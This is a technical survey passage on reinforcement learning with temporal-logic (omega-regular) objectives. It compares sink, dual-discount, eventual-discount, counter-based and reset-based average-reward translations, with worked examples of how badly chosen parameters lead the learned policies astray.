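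A learner can be misled even when the two loops differ by only a factor of two. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, compare a sure loop that accepts every second step with a gamble that, with probability α, leads to a loop accepting every step. They state that the gamble has the higher expected return once α exceeds 1/2, for every γ. Their formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + γ), which falls to 1/2 only as γ approaches 1, but the difference is tiny for the usual discount factors. *DeepLTL* (2024) adapts the example to a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.99, which is probably closer to what a designer would meet in practice and harder to notice in testing.

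Penalising the trap does not reliably fix the scheme. With a penalty of c for each step in the trap, quick averages 0.9 − 0.1c, so any c above 8 makes slow the better choice. But if quick fell into the trap only once in a thousand attempts, c would have to exceed 899. The agent can also be trapped without any change in the automaton's state. A robot locked in a harmless room with no inspection point has violated nothing yet, so the automaton remains in "safe" and there is no trap state to penalise.

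### A sink that pays

Hahn and colleagues repair the scheme by changing the product MDP. They choose a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1 and add a new state t, the sink, which the agent can never leave. Each accepting edge now leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, and with probability ζ the agent continues as before. Only t gives a reward, 1 per step, so the average reward of a policy equals its probability of reaching t. This replaces the goal of taking accepting edges infinitely often with the goal of reaching t once.

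This gives the right answer on the example. After k accepting edges, the chance that the agent has not reached the sink is ζ^k, which tends to zero as k grows. So for any choice of ζ, slow reaches the sink with probability one, however long its loop is, and quick reaches it with probability 0.9. In general, a memoryless policy on the product reaches the sink with probability one exactly when it meets the requirement with probability one.

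The value of ζ does matter when no policy can reach probability one. Suppose one policy meets the requirement with probability 1/2, while another takes 20 accepting edges and then always ends in a trap. The second policy never meets the requirement, but it reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζ^20. For ζ = 0.9 that is about 0.88, so the agent would choose it. For ζ = 0.99 it is about 0.18, and the agent chooses correctly. Hahn and colleagues prove that the best policy for reaching the sink is also the best for the requirement if

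$$(1-\zeta)\,f_{\max} < \delta.$$

Here f_max is the largest expected number of accepting edges that any deterministic memoryless policy takes before it enters a part of the product that it never leaves. The gap δ is the difference in satisfaction probability between the best such policy and the next best.

Even when probability one is attainable, a small ζ causes numerical problems. Hahn and colleagues tested this in 2018 with two chains of 20 states. The first has accepting edges along its length but ends where there are none, and the second has none until it reaches an accepting end component. With ζ = 0.5, the first chain misses the sink only about once in a million runs. After training on 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, their learner estimated that both chains were equally good and mixed them, so it met the requirement with probability 0.5. As ζ approached 1, the estimates separated and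 the probability rose abruptly to 1.

Ties between actions are a more general problem with this construction, because delay does not lower an action's value. In the running example, "stay in W" and "move to I" both have a value of 1, since an agent that stays can always move later. An agent that always breaks the tie by staying never visits I. Hahn and colleagues' software therefore chooses at random among the tied actions, which in this example is enough to visit I infinitely often with probability one.

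### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, keep the product as it is and change the discounting. They mark states as accepting instead of edges, which makes no difference in the examples here. Their rule has two parts:

- In an accepting state, the agent earns 1 − γ_B, and everything that follows is discounted by γ_B.
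- In any other state, it earns nothing, and everything that follows is discounted by γ.

An agent that visits an accepting state at every step earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …), which equals 1. The total can never be higher, so it can approximate a probability. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that each policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability as γ and γ_B both approach 1, provided that γ does so much faster:

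$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}\to 0.$$

In the example, the fast loop is worth 1 and the trap 0, so quick is worth 0.9. Let v be the value of the accepting state in the slow loop. The agent earns 1 − γ_B there, then passes through nine other states before it returns, so

$$v=(1-\gamma_B)+\gamma_B\,\gamma^{9}\,v,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad v=\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\,\gamma^{9}}.$$

The step from the starting state multiplies both actions' values by the same γ, so it can be left out. With γ_B = 0.99 the results are:

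| γ | Value of slow | Value of quick | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.90 | quick |
| 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.90 | quick |
| 0.9999 | 0.92 | 0.90 | slow |
| 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | slow |

The switch comes at about γ = 0.999875. In the first row, the two factors are equal, so the scheme is ordinary discounting apart from the scale. Even with γ = 0.999, which is usually considered high, the nine steps between accepting states reduce the value of slow by nearly half.

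The other factor, γ_B, has to be near 1 for the same reason as ζ. With γ_B = 0.99, a run that passes through 20 accepting states in a row and then falls into a trap earns about 0.18, although it fails. Raising γ_B reduces this false credit but also shrinks 1 − γ_B, so γ has to be even closer to 1.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme in 2019 with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. In one task, a robot on a small grid had to reach a safe cell and stay there. It moved as intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped sideways. The shortest route entered an unsafe cell with probability 0.2, but the robot learned a longer one that reached a safe cell with probability one. The product had only 80 states, yet training took ten million steps, split into 100,000 episodes of 100 steps each.

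### Safe values depend on what the agent doesn't know

Checking whether probability one is attainable requires only the support of the transitions. These reward schemes also depend on the size of the probabilities.

With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the agent chooses slow only if the slow loop accepts at least once every 113 steps. If it accepted every thousandth step, slow would be worth about 0.50 and the agent would choose quick again. Random delays can also lower a policy's value. Suppose that after each accepting state the agent waits in another state, with a one-in-a-million chance of returning at each step. It still returns infinitely often with probability one, but the policy is worth only about 0.011. For any fixed γ and γ_B below 1, a small enough chance of returning makes the value this misleading.

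Bozkurt and colleagues prove that there is a threshold below 1 above which the best policy for the reward is also the best for the requirement. To find it, the designer would need to know the smallest gap between the satisfaction probabilities of different policies, and how long each policy takes to settle and to return to accepting states. The condition on ζ has the same problem, because f_max and δ both depend on the transition probabilities. *Mungojerrie* (2021), which describes a later version of Hahn and colleagues' software, lists several built-in reward schemes and reports that all but one guarantee the highest satisfaction probability. For schemes of this kind, the guarantee assumes that the user has already chosen suitable parameters.

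A designer could respond by setting γ extremely close to 1, but this makes learning slow. Both groups used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate for every state and action and adjusts it after each step. Suppose the initial estimate for a trap state is 1 when the true value is 0. The trap leads only to itself and gives no reward, so each update can at best multiply the estimate by γ. Halving it takes about 69 updates at γ = 0.99 and about 69,000 at γ = 0.99999. With γ = 1 the estimate never falls, which is why Bozkurt and colleagues discount the non-accepting states.

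The differences between actions also become very small. In the running example with γ = 0.99999, moving from W to I at once is worth 0.99999, and waiting one step first is worth 0.99998. A table can store that difference, but a neural network that estimates values to within a percent or so is too imprecise to show which action is better. Kazemi and colleagues cite work by Lehnert and others showing that function approximation can fail for this reason when the planning horizon is long.

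### Why these methods restart the environment

The schemes also rely on episodic training, which repeatedly returns the environment to a starting state. In Hahn and colleagues' construction, a run ends when it reaches the sink. In the quick/slow example, an agent that falls into the trap can't go back and try slow. Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so the agent must be reset. Automata that guess are another reason for restarts. Bozkurt and colleagues note that an agent can't revise a wrong guess but can guess differently in the next episode.

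Restarting is easy in a simulator but much harder in an industrial process that runs continuously. Kazemi and colleagues object that restarting also fits poorly with requirements about a single endless run. Their average-reward translation avoids restarting the environment if the MDP is communicating.

The way an episode ends can also introduce bias. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses tasks that give a single reward for success at the end of an episode. If all episodes have the same length, discounting scales every policy's value equally and doesn't change their ranking. If an episode stops as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, the reward is multiplied by γ^T, where T is the stopping time, so early success counts for more. For example, with γ = 0.999, a policy that succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.9 has a value of 0.89, while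 one that always succeeds at step 200 has a value of only 0.82. Discounting therefore favours the faster but less reliable policy, the same quick/slow mistake as before, even though the task lasts only 200 steps.

### Discounting only where the agent is paid

In the sink construction, the agent gets no reward until it reaches the sink, which takes 1/(1 − ζ) accepting edges on average. With ζ = 0.999, an agent in the slow loop needs about 10,000 steps to earn its first reward. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) therefore give a reward of 1 for every accepting edge and end the run at the sink. The expected total is the probability of reaching the sink divided by 1 − ζ, so policies rank exactly as before. With ζ = 0.999, slow earns 1,000 and quick earns 900.

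They also show that the sink is unnecessary. The designer can give a reward of 1 for the first accepting edge, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third and so on, with no discount for the steps in between. This requires one parameter instead of the two that Bozkurt and colleagues use, and the length of the slow loop no longer affects the result.

Voloshin and colleagues use the same discounting under the name "eventual discounting", and they add a bound on the error for any γ. The satisfaction probability of the policy that the reward selects falls short of the best possible by at most

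$$2\,\log(1/\gamma)\;\sup_\pi O_\pi,$$

where O_π is the expected number of accepting states that policy π visits on runs that fail. If that number is never more than 20, the loss is at most about 0.40 for γ = 0.99 and 0.04 for γ = 0.999. For deterministic memoryless policies on a finite product the supremum is finite. If the agent may also act randomly, it can be infinite. In the running example, an agent might stay in I almost always but have a tiny chance of leaving for H at each step. It can make the expected number of accepting visits before failure as large as it likes by making that chance smaller, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

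Leaving the other steps undiscounted also causes two problems. Staying in W again has exactly the same value as moving to I, and a wrong initial estimate for a trap state again never falls. The second discount factor prevents both, but it brings back the dependence on how long the agent takes between accepting states.

### Counting accepting visits

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, add a counter to the product. It records how many accepting states the agent has visited, up to a cap K, and the reward can depend on the count. In their motivating example, a grid has a row of easily found accepting cells that leads to a dead end, while the agent has to discover the route that can succeed. In their tests the reward rises with the count, so the first few accepting visits bring little reward and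 are less likely to draw the agent into the dead end. A step with reward r is discounted by 1 − r, and all other steps are discounted by γ. Without the counter, the scheme is the same as that of Bozkurt and colleagues.

They also say how to choose the parameters. Let C be the expected number of accepting visits before a failing run settles, C′ the expected number of non-accepting states before a successful run settles, and N the expected number of steps between accepting visits after that. It is then enough to cap each payment at U = 1/C and to set

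$$\gamma = 1-\frac{1}{C\,N+C'}.$$

In the grid example, C and C′ are about 10 and N is 1, so U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95 suffice. For other environments, Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest bounding C and C′ by the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability, and N by the number of states.

Those general bounds do not hold for every MDP. One counterexample is a corridor of ten cells with a dead end beyond the tenth. Each step forward succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends the agent back to the first cell, which is accepting. The agent needs ten successes in a row to reach the dead end, so it visits the first cell 1,024 times on average, while the suggested bound for these 11 states is 22. A bound that holds for every finite MDP must allow for waits that grow exponentially with the number of states, and γ may then be too close to 1 for a computer to tell them apart.

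In the 2023 tests, Shao and Kwiatkowska used a model checker to compute the exact satisfaction probability of each learned policy, and they ran every experiment 100 times. On the grid with the dead end, either U = 0.5 or γ = 0.9 stopped the agent from finding the best policy, but the more cautious values U = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 did not. They also tested a slippery 8-by-8 grid with U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. For 64 states and a smallest probability of 1/3, their general recipe gives about U = 0.005 and γ = 0.99992. The agent learned the task anyway, so the recipe can be far too cautious for some environments, though it can also be not cautious enough for others.

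Much of the improvement came from updating the estimates for every automaton state after each real step, not only the current one. The learner can do this because the designer knows the automaton completely, so it can work out what would have happened from each of the other states. Voloshin and colleagues generate extra training data in a similar way. On the slippery grid, the learners that used these extra updates converged after about 150,000 steps, with or without the counter, while three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. On a larger office task, the extra updates and the counter worked best together, reaching the best policy in 27.5 seconds, compared with 96.8 seconds for the counter alone.

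In the doctoral thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, posted in 2026, Shao (2025) still describes earlier methods with guarantees as impractical because they need too much data and it is unclear how to choose their parameters. Shao keeps the 2023 approach and states that the proofs require finitely many states and actions. In a continuous environment, a run may never settle into a part of the product that it can't leave, so no finite amount of observation can support a guarantee about the endless run. Shao lists removing all assumptions about the environment as an open problem.

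## Average-reward learning with automaton resets

The discounted schemes need parameters very close to 1 and an environment that restarts. In *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that instead maximises average reward and learns from a single unbroken run. The agent can reset the automaton to its starting state at any time, incurring a penalty, while the environment stays where it is. Kazemi and colleagues published the full proofs and further tests in 2026. Their method requires a communicating environment and an absolute liveness specification, so the designer has to handle a requirement like "never H" separately.

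### The reset reward machine

The construction starts from a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs. It adds a reset to every automaton state and pays the following rewards:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Accepting edge | 1 |
| Reset | c, a negative number |
| Anything else | 0 |

A reset takes one step of the product. The learner only needs to track the current environment state and the current automaton state, so it never builds the whole product and doesn't need the transition probabilities.

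Resets matter because the product of a communicating environment and an automaton can fail to be communicating. Kazemi and colleagues illustrate this with the requirement "(FG a) or (FG not-a)", which means that from some point on, a is either always true or always false. The automaton stays in its starting state until it nondeterministically moves to a state for "always a" or a state for "never a", and it can't return from either.

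Suppose the environment has one state labelled a, which the agent must leave after one step, and one state without the label, where it can stay indefinitely. An agent that guesses "always a" is soon proved wrong. Without resets or restarts, it earns nothing for the rest of its run. It also never returns to the automaton's starting state, so it can't learn that the other guess was right.

With resets, the agent can get from any product state (s, q) to any other, (s′, q′), as follows:

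1. It travels through the environment from s to the starting state s₀, which is possible because the environment is communicating. The automaton may end up in any state.
2. It resets the automaton and is now in (s₀, q₀).
3. It follows a path from (s₀, q₀) to (s′, q′). Such a path exists because the product contains only states that are reachable from (s₀, q₀).

The product is therefore communicating, which is the condition that average-reward learning algorithms usually need.

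### Differential Q-learning

Kazemi and colleagues use Differential Q-learning, an algorithm by Wan and colleagues. It keeps a table Q with an estimate for each state and action, plus a single number r̄ that estimates the best average reward. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in s′. The algorithm compares what it has just observed with what it expected:

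$$\delta=\Big(r+\max_{b}Q(s',b)\Big)-\Big(\bar r+Q(s,a)\Big).$$

It then adds αδ to the table entry Q(s, a) and ηαδ to r̄, where α is a step size that shrinks over time and η is a positive constant. All other table entries stay the same.

The algorithm subtracts r̄ from each reward instead of discounting the future. The value of an action then measures how much more or less the agent will collect than if it earned the average at every step. For example, if all estimates start at 0 and α and η are both 0.1, the first accepting edge gives an error of 1. This error raises the edge's table entry to 0.1 and r̄ to 0.01, and from then on a step with no reward counts as a small loss.

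Take the running example without H, so that the agent can only stay in W, stay in I or move between them, and let the requirement be "GF I". An agent that stays in I takes an accepting edge at every step, so the best average is 1. If being in I has value 0, the exact values are:

| State | Action | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | stay | 0 | −2 |
| W | move to I | 0 | −1 |
| I | stay | 1 | 0 |
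| I | move to W | 1 | −1 |

Waiting one more step in W lowers the value by 1, which is as large as the values themselves. With the discount factor of 0.99999 used earlier, the same delay changed a value of about 1 by only 0.00001. Moving later is also worse than moving now, whereas the two tied in the schemes that don't discount ordinary steps.

Wan and colleagues proved that r̄ converges to the best average with probability one, and that the average reward of the greedy policy (the one that always takes the action with the highest estimate) does too. They assumed that:

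- the MDP is communicating;
- the equations for the exact values have only one solution, apart from adding the same constant to every value;
- the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/n;
- the agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often, and none of them infinitely more often than another.

The assumption of a single solution can fail for accepting-edge rewards. Suppose the environment has two inspection points with a long corridor between them. Staying at either one earns the best average, while walking between them loses reward, so no optimal policy keeps visiting both. The equations then don't determine the value of one point relative to the other, and any difference up to the reward lost on the walk is a solution. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) shows that, without this assumption,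 the estimates still converge to a set of solutions, each of which gives an optimal policy.

These theorems don't give the speed of convergence. For RVI Q-learning, a close relative of the algorithm, *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) proves that the greedy policy's expected loss of average reward shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. Each round draws a new sample for every state and action, which a simulator can do but an agent in the middle of a single run cannot. The constant in the bound can also exceed 10^20, for example when it takes up to ten steps on average to get from one state to another and the best policy beats the next best by 0.01 per step. A large reset penalty increases the constant further, because the theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and rescaling the rewards to fit that range shrinks the gap between policies.

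### Why a large enough penalty works

The main lemma is that, if c is sufficiently negative, every memoryless policy on the product that maximises average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the requirement. In a communicating environment, the highest probability of satisfying an absolute liveness specification is either 0 or 1, so these policies satisfy it with probability 1 whenever any policy can satisfy it with positive probability.

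**Endless resetting loses money.** An agent that never resets earns at least 0, since only resets have a negative reward. The best average is therefore at least 0. Now take a deterministic memoryless policy that settles into a part of the product where it keeps resetting forever. Let p be the fraction of its steps that are resets in the long run. Every other step pays at most 1, so its average is at most

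$$p\,c+(1-p).$$

A finite product has only finitely many such policies, so p has a smallest positive value among them, p_min. If c is below −1/p_min, then pc is below −1 and the average is below −p, which is negative. No optimal policy can settle into such a part, so an optimal policy resets only finitely often with probability one.

In a communicating product, the best average reward is the same from every state, so every part of the product where an optimal policy might settle must have that average. If it is above 0, each of these parts contains an accepting edge, because only accepting edges give a positive reward. With probability one, a memoryless optimal policy settles in one of these parts and takes every edge within it infinitely often, including the accepting edges.

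After its last reset, the automaton reads the remaining labels from its starting state and accepts them, so those labels satisfy the requirement. Only finitely many labels come before that reset, and an absolutely live requirement still holds when a finite prefix is added, so the whole run satisfies it.

In the remaining case, the best average is exactly 0. The product then has no accepting end component free of resets, because otherwise the agent could travel to it and earn a positive average. Therefore no policy can satisfy the requirement with probability above zero, so all policies are equally good.

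The quick/slow example from the previous section shows why the environment has to be communicating. "Quick" has the better average there, but it sometimes leads to a trap. If the agent could leave the trap and try again, it would eventually reach the fast loop, so "quick" would also meet the requirement with probability one and preferring frequent accepting edges would do no harm. When failure is permanent, the action with the best average may not be the one most likely to succeed. *Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular Specifications on Continuous-Time MDP* (Falah, Guha and Trivedi, 2023) describes a mission on Mars where the faster route risks a fall into a crevasse. The safe route is better for a single rover, but the risky route is better for a fleet of drones whose owner accepts some losses and wants the most total time in the target zones.

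### A policy that earns the same and fails

The lemma doesn't extend to policies with unlimited memory. Kazemi and colleagues show this with the requirement FG a in an environment with two states, only one of them labelled a, where the agent can stay in either state or move between them. The best average reward is 1, which the agent earns by staying in the labelled state forever.

An agent can stay in the state with a for one step, visit the other state and reset, then stay for two steps before the next visit and reset, then three, and so on. After N rounds it has taken about N²/2 accepting edges. The visits and resets reduce its total reward by a fixed amount per round, so the total loss grows only in proportion to N, and the average reward still tends to 1. But the agent visits the state without a infinitely often, so every run violates FG a.

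This doesn't undermine the learning method, because a greedy policy computed from the final table is memoryless on the product. But to certify an arbitrary policy by its good average, we also need to know that its memory is bounded.

### How large the penalty must be

The proof requires c to be below −1/p_min, but p_min depends on unknown transition probabilities. If the penalty is too small, the agent may earn more reward by repeatedly violating the requirement.

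Suppose the requirement is "(FG a) or (GF b)" and the environment has two loops that meet at a junction. The short loop takes ten steps and passes through nine cells labelled a. The long loop takes 20 steps and passes through one cell labelled b. The junction has neither label, so the agent can't satisfy FG a and has to keep using the long loop, which gives an average reward of 1/20 per step.

But the agent can also keep going round the short loop, guessing "always a" at the junction, collecting nine accepting edges and resetting when it returns. This earns 9 + c every 11 steps and never satisfies the requirement. With c = −1, the average is about 0.73 per step, compared with 0.05 for the long loop. The long loop earns more only when c is below about −8.45. If the short loop had a million cells labelled a, c would have to be below roughly −950,000.

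So the method still has a parameter, c, whose safe range is unknown, like the discount factors and ζ in the earlier schemes. The convergence theorem of Kazemi and colleagues guarantees success "for a suitable value of c". They tuned c by hand in their tests. A value of −1 was enough on eight of the ten tasks, and they used −2 on another and −150 on the last.

### Hard resets

An automaton state is dead if no path leads from it to an accepting edge. Once a run enters a dead state, only a reset can let it reach an accepting edge, and a learner could waste a lot of time before trying one. Kazemi and colleagues therefore redirect every transition into a dead state back to the starting state, with a penalty of c. They call this a hard reset. It requires only the automaton's graph, which the designer has, and it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

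For the requirements this method covers, dead states come from wrong guesses. Kazemi and colleagues prove that a deterministic Büchi automaton accepts an absolute liveness specification exactly when every reachable state accepts at least the sequences that the starting state accepts. An absolute liveness specification is satisfiable, so such an automaton has no reachable dead states. But in the nondeterministic automaton for FG a, if the agent guesses too early that a will hold from then on, the automaton has no available transition when it next reads not-a. A hard reset lets the agent guess again immediately.

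### Environments with states the agent can't revisit

The method also works in some environments that aren't communicating. A weakly communicating MDP has one set of states that the agent can't leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. All other states are transient, meaning that the agent eventually leaves them for good whatever it does. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022) points out that a single run therefore gives the agent only limited experience of the transient states.

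For these environments, Kazemi and colleagues restrict the requirement to fairness specifications. To see why absolute liveness isn't enough, suppose a robot leaves a loading bay through one of two doors. Both lead into the same warehouse, and the robot can't go back. Only the left door has a sign-in desk, and the requirement is "sign in at some point", which is an absolute liveness specification.

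A robot that takes the left door has satisfied the requirement and can earn an average of 1 forever, while one that takes the right door can never satisfy it and earns 0. Resets don't change this, because they can only erase the record that a robot has signed in. The best average in the warehouse therefore depends on which door the robot used, and a robot that chose the right door can no longer learn about the left one. With a fairness specification, what happens in the loading bay doesn't matter.

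### What resets do to safety

A reset erases the automaton's record of the past. This is harmless if the requirement doesn't depend on the past, but "never H" does depend on it. The running example's automaton fails the test for absolute liveness above, because its trap state accepts no sequences while its starting state accepts some.

If a designer adds resets to this automaton anyway, an agent that enters H can incur c, return the automaton to "safe" and keep earning rewards. This effectively weakens the requirement to the earlier one, which allows any finite number of visits to H.

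Receiving the penalty c once doesn't change the long-run average reward. It does affect the values in the learner's table, but the learner then only weighs the hazard against other lost reward and may still choose to cross it. On a different map, the robot might be able to reach I either in two moves by crossing H or by a safe detour of L steps. Staying in I gives a reward of 1 per step, so every step elsewhere loses one unit relative to the average. The route through H takes three steps, including the reset, and loses 3 + |c| in total, while the detour loses L. With c = −1, the greedy policy crosses the hazard whenever the detour takes more than four steps.

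Deleting actions to enforce the safety half, as described earlier, and learning only the other half fixes this. In the original running example, deletion leaves W and I, and the agent can stay where it is or move between them.

The designer then has to check that the remaining MDP is still communicating. According to Wan, Yu and Sutton, an MDP is communicating exactly when a policy that gives every available action a non-zero probability keeps returning to every state. For a finite MDP, the designer can test this by checking that the graph of possible transitions has a path from every state to every other.

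The reduced example passes the test. The remaining requirement, "GF I", needs an automaton with only one state, so a reset changes nothing and the product is the same as the environment. Differential Q-learning finds the values in the table above, and its policy is to go to I and stay there. The agent never visits H and visits I infinitely often. It earns no money, though, because the original reward for staying in I is 0 and the accepting-edge reward does not depend on that reward.

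Deletion can also disconnect an environment. If the only way back from I to W led through H, then after deleting H the agent could still move from W to I but could never return. The remaining MDP wouldn't be communicating, or even weakly communicating, because the agent could also stay in W forever, so the convergence theorem would no longer apply. The designer could restart the environment during training or treat each end component as a separate learning problem.

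The remedy also gives up part of the method's main advantage, because deletion, unlike resets, requires the designer to know which transitions are possible.

### Tests with and without restarts

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with those of Hahn and Bozkurt on communicating environments. They first trained all three without restarts. For each method and task, they drew 200 random parameter combinations and trained with each for ten million steps. The discount factor ranged from 0.99 to 0.99999, ζ and γ_B from 0.5 to 0.995, and the size of the reset penalty from 1 to 200.

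On many tasks, none of the 200 combinations for the older methods produced a policy with any chance of meeting the requirement. On every task, at least some combinations for the reset method met it with probability one. However, the older methods were tested in conditions they weren't designed for. The comparison is strong evidence that they need restarts, but we can't learn much from it about how good their rewards are when restarts are available.

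Kazemi and colleagues therefore also allowed the older methods to restart and tuned the parameters of all three by hand to minimise training time. A model checker confirmed that the learned policies were optimal. These are the average training times over five runs for six of the ten tasks, in seconds:

| Task | Product states | Resets, no restarts | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
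| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| frozenLarge | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Across the ten tasks, the reset method was the fastest on three, the slowest on three and in between on three, and all three methods tied on the other. Learning was harder for the reset method because it had to recover from its own mistakes, while the other two regularly returned to a good starting state. Excluding a task that takes hundredths of a second, its times were worst relative to the best competitor's on the two largest products. Recovering without restarts may slow learning more as the product grows, but two tasks are too few to tell. All the environments are small enough for a table of values, and Kazemi and colleagues leave neural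 networks to future work.

### A translation for every omega-regular requirement

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) takes a different approach that covers every omega-regular requirement, including safety, in every finite MDP. Its reward machine has no penalty to tune, but it needs much more memory and is harder to learn from.

They first show that some memory is necessary. In the earlier example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the designer attaches rewards directly to steps in the environment, visiting the station once and then staying on the road earns the same long-run average as never leaving the road, whatever the rewards are. Any rewards that make the first policy optimal therefore also make the second optimal, even though it never visits the station.

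Even if the machine tracked the automaton state, giving a reward of 1 for every step inside an accepting end component would also reward an agent that stays in W forever. Le and colleagues avoid this by using accepting *simple* end components, which have exactly one action in each state. An agent that follows these actions visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability one, including an accepting state. Every accepting end component contains an accepting simple one, which an algorithm can find by repeatedly removing surplus actions while keeping a path to an accepting state.

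The running example has two such components that together cover W and I:

- Component 1: stay in I.
- Component 2: move from W to I, and from I to W.

When a state belongs to several components, the machine uses the one with the lowest number. It therefore prescribes "move to I" in W and "stay" in I. It gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends in a covered state, as long as the agent has always taken the prescribed actions. After one deviation, all later rewards are 0.

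This is very strict. An agent that waits in W for one step and then visits I forever meets the requirement but has an average of 0. The strictness does no harm because Le and colleagues prove two facts:

- No policy's average is higher than its probability of meeting the requirement. Each run averages either 0 or 1, and apart from a set of runs with probability zero, it averages 1 only if it meets the requirement.
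- For every policy, there is another whose average is at least as high as the first policy's probability of meeting the requirement. It copies the first policy until it enters one of the simple components and follows the prescriptions from then on.

The best average therefore equals the best probability, and a policy that maximises the average also maximises the probability. This holds even when no policy can achieve probability one. For example, if the move from W to I leads to H with probability 1/10, the best average from W is 9/10. A policy whose average is within ε of the best also has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best.

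### What the machine must know

To compute the simple components, the designer has to know which transitions have nonzero probability, but not their exact probabilities. With this knowledge, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

Without it, the machine has to record every product transition seen. It computes simple components from this record and rewards the agent for following them. The machine may be wrong at first. For example, if the agent has moved from W to I a hundred times without slipping, the machine treats the move as safe. When the agent does slip, the machine adds the new transition to its record and recalculates the components. If the agent has lost its rewards by deviating, a newly discovered transition also gives it another chance to earn them. An agent that follows a component forever will, with probability one, eventually see all of that component's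 possible transitions, so the probability that a false component yields rewards forever is zero.

The number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of conceivable product transitions. Even the running example, with three environment states, two automaton states and up to three actions, has as many as 54 such transitions if the designer doesn't know which ones can occur, which gives 2^54 possible records, or more than 10^16. A program could create records only as they arise, but a Q-learning table would still need a new set of states for each new record.

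### In what sense learning converges

The products from this translation are generally not communicating, since an agent can permanently stop receiving reward, so Differential Q-learning's guarantee doesn't apply. Le and colleagues instead solve a series of discounted problems in a simulator. In stage k, they set the discount factor to 1 − 1/k and run an existing algorithm that, with probability at least 1 − 1/k², finds a policy whose discounted value is within 1/k of the best.

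In a finite MDP, once the discount factor is close enough to 1, every policy that is optimal for the discounted reward is also optimal for the average reward. There are also only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so the accuracy eventually becomes fine enough to separate the optimal ones from the rest. Le and colleagues extend the argument to policies that act randomly. The failure probabilities 1/k² add up to about 1.64, so the expected number of failed stages is finite. With probability one, therefore, only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

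The user can't tell when that stage has arrived. Le and colleagues give no finite-time guarantee, and they cite a proof that none is possible for average rewards or temporal logic without further knowledge of the environment. They report no experiments.

Later work tries to make learning in such products more practical. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) splits a non-communicating MDP into communicating parts, runs RVI Q-learning within each part, and then solves a smaller problem that links the parts. In principle, this method could replace the series of discounted problems.

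Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, object that the discount factors in Le and colleagues' method are unrelated to the environment's structure, so the theorem gives no insight into when optimal policies appear. They drop rewards and directly learn how to reach a target set. For an omega-regular requirement, the target is the region of the product where the requirement can be satisfied with probability one.

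Their algorithm also works in stages. In stage k, it uses 1/2^k as a lower bound on the smallest transition probability and simulates the environment often enough to find a policy within 1/2^k of the best. If the bound is correct, the stage fails with probability at most 1/2^k. Once 1/2^k is below both the smallest transition probability and the gap between the best policies and the next best, every successful stage gives an exactly optimal policy. For example, if the smallest probability is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01, this happens at stage 7, and the chance that at least one stage from then on fails is at most 1/64.

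Le and colleagues' theorem already implies that all policies are optimal after some finite stage, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing only convergence in value. The newer analysis links that stage to properties of the environment. Calculating the stage in advance would still require the gap and the smallest probability, which are unknown to the learner. However, Palasamudram and colleagues implemented their algorithm and report that it quickly produced optimal policies on standard benchmarks.

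## What the requirement costs in average reward

An agent that stays in I forever meets the running requirement, "never visit H, and visit I infinitely often", and earns nothing. An agent that works in W and occasionally goes to I also meets it and can earn almost 1 per step. So the requirement explains only part of what the idle agent loses. Two definitions separate the parts:

- The price of the requirement is the best average reward with no requirement, minus the least upper bound on the average reward of policies that meet it with probability one.
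- The shortfall of a policy is that least upper bound minus what the policy earns.

Part of the drop in average reward after adding a requirement is unavoidable for any policy that meets it, and the rest is a shortfall that a better policy can reduce. An experiment that reports only the total drop does not separate the two.

The definitions use a least upper bound because there may be no best policy, only better and better ones. They exclude policies that violate the requirement, however much reward those policies collect. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) follows the same convention and assigns no value, rather than a low one, to a system that violates its specification. If no policy meets the requirement with probability one, the loss in average reward is undefined.

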